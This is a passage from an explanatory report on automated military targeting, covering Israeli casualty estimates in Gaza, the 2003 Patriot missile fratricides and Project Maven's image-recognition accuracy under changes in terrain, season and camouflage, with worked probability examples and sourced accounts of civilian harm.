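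Israel could make such checks in at least some cases. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that militants there lacked real air defences, so Israeli aircraft could watch the territory almost constantly. New Lines Magazine reconstructed five Israeli strikes in Beirut and found that in one, the military had located a man inside a shared home and confined the blast to his room. His wife and child survived, though an expert the magazine consulted attributed their survival to luck. Szor told AFP that *NAZA* shows how operators could use spyware to listen through the phones of people in a building before bombing it, according to Búsqueda's *‘NAZA’ revela en Venecia testimonios de militares israelíes sobre las matanzas*. These examples do not show that the military could have observed thousands of targets this closely.

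Unlike the area-wide estimate, a count for the building itself would start from the assumption that all ten residents were still there. Staff would subtract only those they had good evidence had left, then add any relatives or strangers seen moving in. They would treat a lack of phone signals as missing information, not as evidence that the house was empty.

No published trial has tested any of these practices in Gaza, and there are no figures for how many deaths they would have prevented. The military could have collected some data by comparing its estimate before each strike with the number of people found afterwards. But the sources in the 2025 +972 Magazine article said it did not carry out such assessments, and Sylvia (2025), in the yearbook of the Spanish think tank IEMed, lists their absence among the concerns about Israel's targeting tools. Without them, the military could not know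 how far its estimates were wrong or whether a change had improved them.

Better counts also help only if commanders act on them. Several of +972 Magazine's sources attributed the mass killing of civilians more to permissive rules than to mistaken estimates. Under a limit of 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, a correct count of ten would not have stopped a strike. B. said the military lowered the limit to five for a time after the first week of the war. Attacks then became very difficult, because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home.

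## The Patriot missile battery in 2003: automatic identification with missing information

In Gaza, planners could count a person as gone when their phone stopped transmitting. A missing signal also led to a fatal mistake in the 2003 Iraq war, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet whose identification equipment had failed. About ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot is an air-defence system with a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer classified objects on the radar using rules written by programmers, not machine learning.

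The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Up to 40 American Patriot units and 22 from four allied countries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. They had no orders to attack aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. In addition to the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy system.

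### How the battery identified the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when the crew of a Patriot battery saw on their display the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. According to the British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent the aircraft an identification signal and received no reply, and the crew launched a missile.

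The computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they replied to identification signals. Programmers had based the criteria on the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, which made them so broad that a jet descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

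In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ground station sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Coalition aircraft used several modes, including the encrypted Mode 4 and the simpler, unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault. Ground staff had tested it successfully before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the flight. They thought the most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew did not know that they needed to use the procedures for flying without IFF.

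The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would have helped only if the Tornado's Mode 1 was still working.

The battery also had poor communications. Its equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The investigators thought that with a better view of nearby air traffic, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. A short delay would probably have prevented the shootdown too, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

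The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command said the transponder's failure had caused the misidentification and the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but considered the rules part of the problem, and it listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The British account is more useful for anyone designing such a system, because some transponders will always fail.

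### The F/A-18 and the false missile track

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a human check before each launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes the change in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders kept the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

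On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. According to Central Command's findings, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile heading for it and the unit it was protecting. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. One of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

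Hawley gives a different account of the order. He writes that the officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The officer had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. According to Hawley, the supposed missile was a false track caused by radar interference. When the interceptor neared its target, it began searching with its own seeker and found White's jet.

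The two batteries' reports may not have been independent. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars stood close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track. If that happened here, both reports came from the same error, as when the databases agreed in the Belgrade case. The new launcher procedure did not help because it added a human step without giving the person new information about the target.

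### What a missing reply shows

A missing reply is some evidence that a target is an enemy, because a missile never replies. It is a mistake to treat it as strong evidence without considering how many friendly aircraft also fail to reply. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how large this mistake can be. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

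Suppose there are 1,000 friendly aircraft on the radar for every missile, so the odds that any one track is friendly are 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that 2 percent of friendly aircraft fail to reply and that missiles never reply. The rule multiplies the original odds by how likely silence is from a friendly aircraft, divided by how likely it is from a missile:

1,000 × (0.02 ÷ 1) = 20

After a missing reply, the odds are still 20 to 1 that the track is friendly, a probability of about 95 percent. Of the 1,000 friendly aircraft, 20 do not reply, and neither does the one missile, so 20 of the 21 tracks that do not reply are friendly.

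The answer is very different during a real missile attack, when there may be many missiles and few friendly aircraft.

| Friendly tracks for each missile | Odds that a silent track is friendly | Probability that it is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 50 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 1 | 1 to 50 | 2% |

A track that doesn't reply can therefore be almost certainly a friendly aircraft in one situation and almost certainly a missile in another, so no fixed rule about missing replies can be right in both. According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have operated in conditions like those in the bottom row, where heavy automation made sense. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights in Iraq and nine engagements of ballistic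 missiles, which it gave as a ratio of about 4,000 to 1. Starting from those odds, a silent track would be friendly about 99 percent of the time. Flights are only a rough substitute for radar tracks, since several batteries could detect the same aircraft many times.

The 2 percent failure rate may also be too low. The board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. If 10 percent of friendly aircraft failed to reply, a missing reply would be weaker evidence of an enemy, and the odds in the first row would rise to 100 to 1 in favour of a friendly aircraft.

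Repeating the signal does not necessarily help. If failures were independent, a friendly aircraft would fail to reply twice with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, and the odds would shift to 5 to 2 in favour of a missile. But a transponder that has lost power will not reply to any signal. In that case, the second missing reply adds almost no information, and the track is still about 95 percent likely to be friendly.

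Patriot classified a silent object as a missile only if it also flew like one. Suppose every missile meets the broad criteria for a missile's flight path, and so do 10 percent of silent friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft would then cause two alarms for every one caused by a missile, instead of 20, so two out of three alarms would still be false. If narrower criteria fit only 1 percent of silent friendly aircraft and still fit every missile, five out of six alarms would be real. This supports the British inquiry's view that the criteria should have matched Iraq's actual missiles. But narrow criteria could miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

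Even a very reliable system will make some mistakes if it makes enough identifications. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. If there were two million observations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful launch, the expected number of wrongful launches would be two.

### The cost of waiting

Holding fire can also kill people. In 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software caused the failure, not hesitation by the crew, but the deaths show what can happen when a missile gets through.

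Whether a crew should fire depends on how many people each kind of mistake would kill, as well as on the odds. Suppose each wrongful shot kills a crew of two, and each missile that gets through kills 28 people. At odds of 20 to 1, shooting at every silent track would kill 40 friendly airmen for each missile stopped, so fewer people would die if the crew held fire. If there were 500 friendly aircraft for each missile instead of 1,000, the odds would be 10 to 1, and shooting would kill 20 airmen to save 28 people. On these figures, it could be right to fire at a track that is about 91 percent likely to be friendly. This crude calculation assumes that every shot hits and that the crew must decide at once. A few more seconds of watching would probably have been enough to identify the Tornado.

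After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for asking permission to be practical, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles for it to intercept.

An attack in June 2025 shows why such a restriction could be dangerous. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that American forces use. According to a Qatari general quoted by Janes, air defences shot down the first seven missiles before they reached Qatari territory and then intercepted 11 of another 12. The last landed inside the base but caused no casualties. U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) credits American and Qatari Patriot batteries with the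 defence. A crew that knows such an attack is under way has good reason to start by assuming that a track is much less likely to be friendly.

But some mistakes are avoidable even when the odds are lower. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the ship's group was under attack at the time and had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators still found the incident entirely avoidable and concluded that the ship's captain poorly understood what was happening around him.

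### Which remedies the military adopted

Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, writes that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. Ding blames a development process in which contractors received operators' feedback only when the design was nearly finished.

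The British investigators proposed, among other measures, closer coordination between air-route planners and those running operations. The commander who reviewed their report added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit should warn of every type of IFF failure. The test would have revealed the faulty transponder if it had already failed by then, and a cockpit warning would also have covered a later failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that the recommendations were being carried out. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the links between air-defence systems, and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft.

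The Army made some of these changes. Hawley reports that it increased oversight of decisions to fire, and that instructors now use incidents like those in Iraq to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications. Ding also mentions software upgrades and changes to the operators' controls. Hawley does not list narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles among the changes.

Better links between batteries have taken longer. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* describes the Army's decision to use one command system for all its missile defences, starting with Patriot and THAAD, another interceptor system. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, a commentary on the 2026 war with Iran, still warns that batteries unable to share precise tracks in real time may fire at the same threat. Sharing track data would have helped most with the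 Tornado. With the F/A-18, the batteries did share their reports, which made the false track more convincing, so links between batteries help only if users can also see whether two reports come from independent measurements.

The evidence that training has solved the problem is weak. Hawley wrote that, as of 2017, the Army had not made training much longer and moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

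### From written rules to learned models

Because people had written Patriot's rules, investigators could see that its criteria for identifying missiles were too broad and recommend tighter ones. A learned model usually has no single rule that someone can correct this way. It would infer what a missing reply means from its training examples. If almost every friendly aircraft in those examples had a working transponder, the model would learn that a missing reply nearly always means an enemy, and it would be wrong more often in a war where transponders failed. A language model can make a similar mistake when an expected report never arrives.

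The starting odds can also be hidden in the training data. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of each object type so that it sees enough of the rare one. With the figures above, a model trained on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft would give a silent track a 98 percent probability of being a missile. In airspace with 1,000 friendly aircraft for each missile, the same track would be 95 percent likely to be friendly. Developers can correct the output for the real odds, but somebody has to estimate those odds and update them when an attack begins. The same problem produces false alarms when image-recognition software searches for rare targets.

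In both kinds of system, designers can record why information is missing. "No reply", "signal not sent" and "codes not loaded" mean different things, and only the first is evidence about the aircraft. In 2003, the lack of a Mode 1 reply showed only that the battery did not have the codes. Testers can also remove inputs, first one at a time and then in combinations that operators have not rehearsed, to see whether the system becomes less confident or just gives the wrong answer.

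## Project Maven's image recognition: accuracy when terrain, season and camouflage change

Project Maven's image-recognition software learns from labelled pictures, whereas programmers wrote Patriot's rules by hand. Maven's accuracy therefore depends on how closely a battlefield resembles those pictures. In Somalia in 2017, early Maven algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. A year later, in Afghanistan, they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

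The software has improved since then, but it is hard to tell by how much. Lawfare notes that the programme's budget is classified and that the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. Most public accuracy figures therefore come from officials who spoke to journalists.

### How an image classifier learns

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each point. The classifier combines these numbers using millions of adjustable weights and produces a score for each label. During training, developers give the classifier a picture that a person has labelled "tank". If it assigns "tank" a probability of 20 percent, the training software calculates a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.61. At 90 percent, the penalty would be only 0.11. The software calculates how a small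 change in each weight would alter the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next picture. Training one Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to the review of Manson's book.

This procedure does not separate the tank from its surroundings. If most of the tanks in the pictures stand on yellow ground, the classifier can lower its penalty by responding to turrets or to dark shapes on yellow. It will do well on new pictures from the same desert, and the weakness will appear only when the background changes.

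Snow hides the ground and the tops of vehicles, removing edges the classifier relied on. A new viewing angle can change an object's apparent shape: a launcher shows wheels and a cab from the side but little more than a long rectangle from above. Dust lowers the contrast, and camouflage nets break up the outline. Damage also changes a vehicle's shape, and according to the review, Maven's algorithms had difficulty recognizing Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

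Changes in terrain, season and camouflage are all examples of distribution shift. If *x* is an image and *y* is what it shows, the probability of the pair is P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*), where P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that an image like this shows that object. Either term can change. Snow mainly changes P(*x*), the mix of images. If an army starts to carry rockets in ordinary white lorries, P(*y* | *x*) changes, because a picture of a white lorry may now show a rocket carrier. More pictures of winter would help with the snow, but developers would need new intelligence to relabel the lorries.

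### The published accuracy figures

In the best-known figures, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in snow and other bad conditions. Military Times repeated these figures in 2026, describing them as Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report. They are therefore at least two years old and cannot establish how accurate Maven is now. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of the Bloomberg report, which describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. A program searched satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it before sending a message to a rocket launcher.

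The figures are also hard to interpret. "Correctly identified" could mean the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right, and Military Times gives no rate of false alarms. Maven's 30 percent in bad weather is also not comparable with the analysts' 84 percent overall, because snow makes the work harder for people too.

An overall accuracy rate also depends on the mix of pictures in the test. Suppose a model is right 66 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent in snow. If one test picture in six is snowy, its overall accuracy is 60 percent. In a winter campaign where four pictures in five are snowy, the same model would be right only 37 percent of the time.

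According to the review of Manson's book, models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) says the book also reports that first-generation models detected less than 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent.

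More recent figures are scarce. The review reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed, or 1,000 in an area 10 km by 10 km. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was describing drones like his own, not Maven, and thought the technology worked better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. CSIS writes that Maven Smart System's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but it gives no new detection rate, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

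### Wrong three times in four and 90 percent confident

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described tests of an experimental targeting program, first reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well with data from its first sensor, which searched for one surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy fell to about 25 percent, while its stated confidence was about 90 percent.

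Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it cannot show which change lowered the score. Simpson also didn't say how many images were used. The result is good evidence that a model can fail badly without its confidence falling, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

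To measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, testers sort its answers into groups of similar confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and actual accuracy. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *N* is the total number of answers. If every answer in the Air Force test had a confidence near 90 percent, they would all fall into one group and the error would be 65 percentage points.

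Simpson said the algorithm was not at fault because the Air Force had trained it on the wrong data. He was right about the source of the errors, but the developers could still have built software that did not give confident answers for angles missing from its training data.

### Civilian tests on other years and countries

Civilian researchers have measured distribution shift in satellite images under more controlled conditions. *WILDS* (2020) adapted a collection of images from over 200 countries, taken between 2002 and 2018, into a test called FMoW-WILDS. A model classifies each image as one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes how the test separates the effect of time by using one set of 11,327 images from 2002 to 2013, the same period as the training images, and another of 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.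 Researchers also report accuracy for the worst of five world regions, which in that study was generally Africa. Africa had fewer training images than any region except Oceania, but models usually did better on Oceania, so the number of images cannot be the whole explanation.

*Wild-Time* (2022) used the same kind of images to study change over time. With standard training, accuracy was 58.1 percent on images from the training period and 54.1 percent on later ones, and it fell further as the years passed.

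A loss of four points is far smaller than Maven's fall from 70 to 30 percent. One likely reason is that the civilian models were trained on images from around the world and identified places such as shopping malls, which change little in a few years and aren't camouflaged. The comparison suggests that a model trained on varied data loses accuracy slowly, while one trained on a single type of terrain can fail as soon as it is used elsewhere. The tasks differed too much for the comparison to establish this.

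Newer studies have mostly tested ways to reduce the loss in accuracy. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) adapted four versions of CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned pictures, to satellite images. Its method is designed to keep the adapted model's outputs close to the original's, and it consistently improved accuracy on unfamiliar places and dates. The paper describes training images from 45 countries and test images from 17 others, all taken between 2014 and 2017. This differs from the design in *WILDS*, so the results may not be comparable with the earlier ones. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) also reports gains on these images, with each continent treated as a separate domain.

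Continents may be too coarse a unit, because places on one continent can differ so much, so *OT on the Map* (2026) measures the shift between individual countries or regions. It uses 152,196 images from 2016 and 2017 only, so that changes over time do not distort the comparison. Before a war, an armed force could use such a measure to find out which countries look least like its training data. But the study selected the 25 places with the most training pictures, and the places a military knows least about are the most likely to lack pictures.

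None of these tests includes camouflaged vehicles or an opponent who adapts. They are more useful for showing that a shift occurs and how to measure it than for estimating how large it would be for a missile launcher under a camouflage net.

### Searching for 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles

As with change detection, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when targets are rare. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. In clear weather, software detects 84 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,950 vehicles. It finds 42 launchers and raises about 100 false alarms, so about 30 percent of its alerts are right. If in snow it detects 30 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 3 percent of the other vehicles, about 5 percent of its alerts are right.

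| Detection rate and false-alarm rate (illustrative) | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% and 1% | 42 | 8 | about 100 | 30% |
| 60% and 1% | 30 | 20 | about 100 | 23% |
| 30% and 3% | 15 | 35 | about 299 | 5% |

The detection rates resemble the published figures, but the false-alarm rates are invented. The table shows that a modest rise in false alarms can lower the share of correct alerts more than a large fall in detection can. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 1 percent in snow, about 13 percent of the alerts would have been correct.

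Human review helps, but how much depends on the quality of the alerts. Suppose an analyst correctly confirms 84 percent of the real launchers and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false alarms. In clear weather, the analyst would confirm about 35 launchers and 5 other vehicles, so 88 percent of the confirmed targets would be launchers. In snow, the same analyst would confirm about 13 launchers and 15 other vehicles, so more than half of the confirmed targets would not be launchers. The true result would probably be worse, because snow would also make the images harder for the analyst to read. At 72 seconds per alert, reviewing the alerts from the snowy images would take one person more than six hours.

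The result reverses when a large share of the objects are hostile. Manson told Jon Bateman in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that some officials would accept less precise algorithms in a war at sea, once civilian ships had time to leave the area. If half of 10,000 vessels were hostile, even the software from the bottom row would find 1,500 of them and raise 150 false alarms, so 91 percent of its alerts would be right. That depends on the civilians having left, and the estimates of who remained in parts of Gaza show how uncertain such an assumption can be.

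### Did Maven make strikes more accurate?

Officers and companies often claim that AI improves accuracy. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting for the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, said in October 2021 that AI had improved accuracy in a simulated fight and cut decision times from as long as five hours to one hour, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. According to Bot Mutiny, Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians" in war.

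Manson's book gives an example that supports the claim. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst, after 40 seconds, noticed a shepherd who had walked into view. Staff later ran Maven on the same video, and it detected the man in less than a second. That speed could save a life, but this was one video, which staff had picked because they already knew a person was in it. The test could not show how often Maven would miss a shepherd or mistake a rock for one.

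*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars in November, compared the alleged US strikes that Airwars had documented in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven's software arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny, the number of strikes rose from 64 to 153, the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

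The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the additional deaths. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose by six percentage points, but chance alone could produce a gap that size, because the standard error of the difference is about five points with 64 strikes in one group and 153 in the other.

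American policy changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let less senior officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths even without new software. A separate investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, also using Airwars data, linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*.

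US Africa Command has confirmed six civilian deaths in Somalia over the years, while Airwars estimates up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which cites The Guardian.

Shabibi's companion article to the study, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, in The Intercept, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It does not claim to have shown that Maven caused the rise in deaths, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Still, Maven was meant partly to find more targets faster, which is consistent with the larger number of strikes. If it did so, it could have contributed to more civilian deaths without making individual strikes less accurate.

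A 2019 strike in Syria shows how this could happen. While US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm labourers, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who said they had been driving him home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

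Maven's detection was correct by the usual measure, because there was a vehicle. But the label "vehicle" doesn't identify the people inside or where they are going. A higher detection rate can therefore put more civilians in danger unless staff have the time and information to identify what the software finds. In Barakat's case, they apparently had little of either, since most of the surveillance was trained on the compound.

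AI might protect civilians more effectively by gathering other information. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* suggests using AI to search phone locations, recent photographs and aid workers' reports, because no-strike lists can be out of date. To test any of these claims, the military would have to record which strikes used AI, which version they used and which rules applied, then compare civilian harm among strikes under the same rules. That comparison would remove most of the doubts about the Somalia study.

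### Testing by season, region and viewing angle

The simplest protection is to test the software in the conditions where units will use it and report its accuracy in each condition separately. The test pictures must come from places and dates that the developers kept out of training. Otherwise, the test may include another photograph of a tank from the training pictures, which can make the model look more accurate than it is.

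To estimate an accuracy of around 50 percent to within 10 percentage points, with the usual 95 percent confidence, testers need 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1², or about 96 pictures. Four seasons, five regions and three viewing angles make 60 combinations, so testing each one would take about 5,800 labelled pictures of the same type of target in total. Browne and Bailey accept that an AI system may need thousands of simulated test cases and that this can delay its deployment, but think the consequences of failure in combat justify it.

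Pictures of enemy missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians, according to the Defense One article. Researchers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. These are useful for finding failures, because a model that cannot recognise a launcher in artificial snow is unlikely to recognise one in real snow. A model that passes the artificial test may still fail in real snow, because the synthetic images may lack whatever makes real snow difficult, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

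Commanders could use the test results to set limits on where a model is used. If it finds 70 percent of vehicles in desert but 30 percent in jungle, staff can switch off its alerts in jungle or require more evidence before acting on them. The test doesn't improve the model, but staff need it to know where the model is less reliable.

### Recalibration and abstention

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a number *T* before converting them into percentages. The model gave the donkey cart from the first section scores of 1 for "person" and 3 for "vehicle", which became "vehicle, 88 percent". With *T* = 2 the confidence falls to 73 percent, and with *T* = 4 it falls to 62 percent. Developers choose the value of *T* that best fits a set of labelled pictures.

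The model still labels the cart a "vehicle" at every value of *T*, because dividing both scores by the same number cannot change which is larger. Recalibration would have made the Air Force program less confident, but the program would still have been wrong three times in four. A value of *T* also fits only the conditions in which developers set it. One set on clear summer pictures may leave the model far too confident in snow, so each season or sensor may need its own value. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines how much distribution shift affects calibration in geospatial foundation models, which are large models trained on satellite data and then adapted to many tasks.

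If a model's confidence scores are reliable, designers can set a threshold below which it abstains and passes the image to a person. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 images. If it abstains on the 40 where it is least confident, and would have been right on only 12 of those, it is right on 48 of the remaining 60, or 80 percent. But if its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, as can happen when conditions change, it will be right on only about 36 of the remaining 60. Accuracy is then still about 60 percent, and analysts have 40 more images to check. In the Air Force test, a confidence threshold of 80 percent would probably have stopped very few of the wrong answers.

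The right threshold depends on the action that follows an alert. Sending a drone to take another look does little harm if the alert is wrong, so a low threshold may be enough. If commanders consider hitting a wrong vehicle 19 times as bad as letting a launcher escape, they should strike only when the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is above 19 ÷ 20, or 95 percent. Without further evidence, none of the alerts in the launcher example comes close to 95 percent.

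### Recognising unfamiliar images

A separate check can test whether an image resembles the training data. The software reduces each training picture to a list of a few hundred numbers that summarise its shapes and textures. It does the same for a new picture and flags it if its list is too far from the nearest training lists. If developers set the distance limit so that the software flags 1 percent of ordinary pictures, analysts would review 100 of every 10,000 unnecessarily.

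Some shifts can be detected without such a calculation, because satellites and drones usually record the time, position and viewing angle of each picture. A program could compare these with the range in the training data and display "no training data for this angle" instead of a percentage. This check would easily have caught the difference in angle that Simpson described. It gets surprisingly little attention for such a simple check, compared with more sophisticated ones.

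Checks for unfamiliar images can flag too many pictures or too few. On the first day of heavy snow, they might flag every picture, and analysts would have to search by hand again. They would not flag a good decoy, because it closely resembles the training images. They also would not have helped at Barisha, where the vehicle was probably ordinary.

### Monitoring the model in use

A fixed model can become less accurate as the world changes, because its weights stay the same until somebody retrains it. Manson described this "algorithmic drift" to Bateman as the tendency of algorithms to become less accurate with use, but use alone does not cause it. Monitoring is meant to detect the change before the errors do harm.

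Analysts who confirm or reject Maven's labels already produce the data needed to detect a drop in accuracy. In the launcher example, about 30 of every 100 alerts are right in clear weather, and chance would normally move that figure by four or five either way. If snow reduces it to 5, the change will be obvious within 100 alerts. But if tired analysts confirm most alerts out of habit, the record will show high accuracy even while the software is failing.

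Missed targets are much harder to monitor, because nobody reviews vehicles that the software did not flag. In snow, the software would miss 35 launchers among about 9,700 unflagged vehicles, and a random sample of 200 of those vehicles would contain fewer than one launcher on average. A better method is to place vehicles at known locations in similar terrain, as the Army did with its decommissioned tank, and count how many the software finds.

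Researchers have also developed ways to monitor models on new, unlabelled images. *Suitability Filter* (2025) offers a statistical framework for evaluating classifiers in use and tests it on FMoW-WILDS, which has 76,863 training images from before 2014. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes measures of how stable a model is, when its decline begins and how well it adapts. A single average can hide these differences, which matter because a model that loses ten points overnight needs a different response from one that loses a point a year.

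### Retraining during a war

Maven's use in Ukraine is the best-known example of rapid retraining. Manson told Bateman that in early 2022 the AI "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". Staff collected more satellite images and pressed Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division to improve the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training data. According to the review of Manson's book, the software began to find targets, and on one day that year it found more than 260 potential ones.

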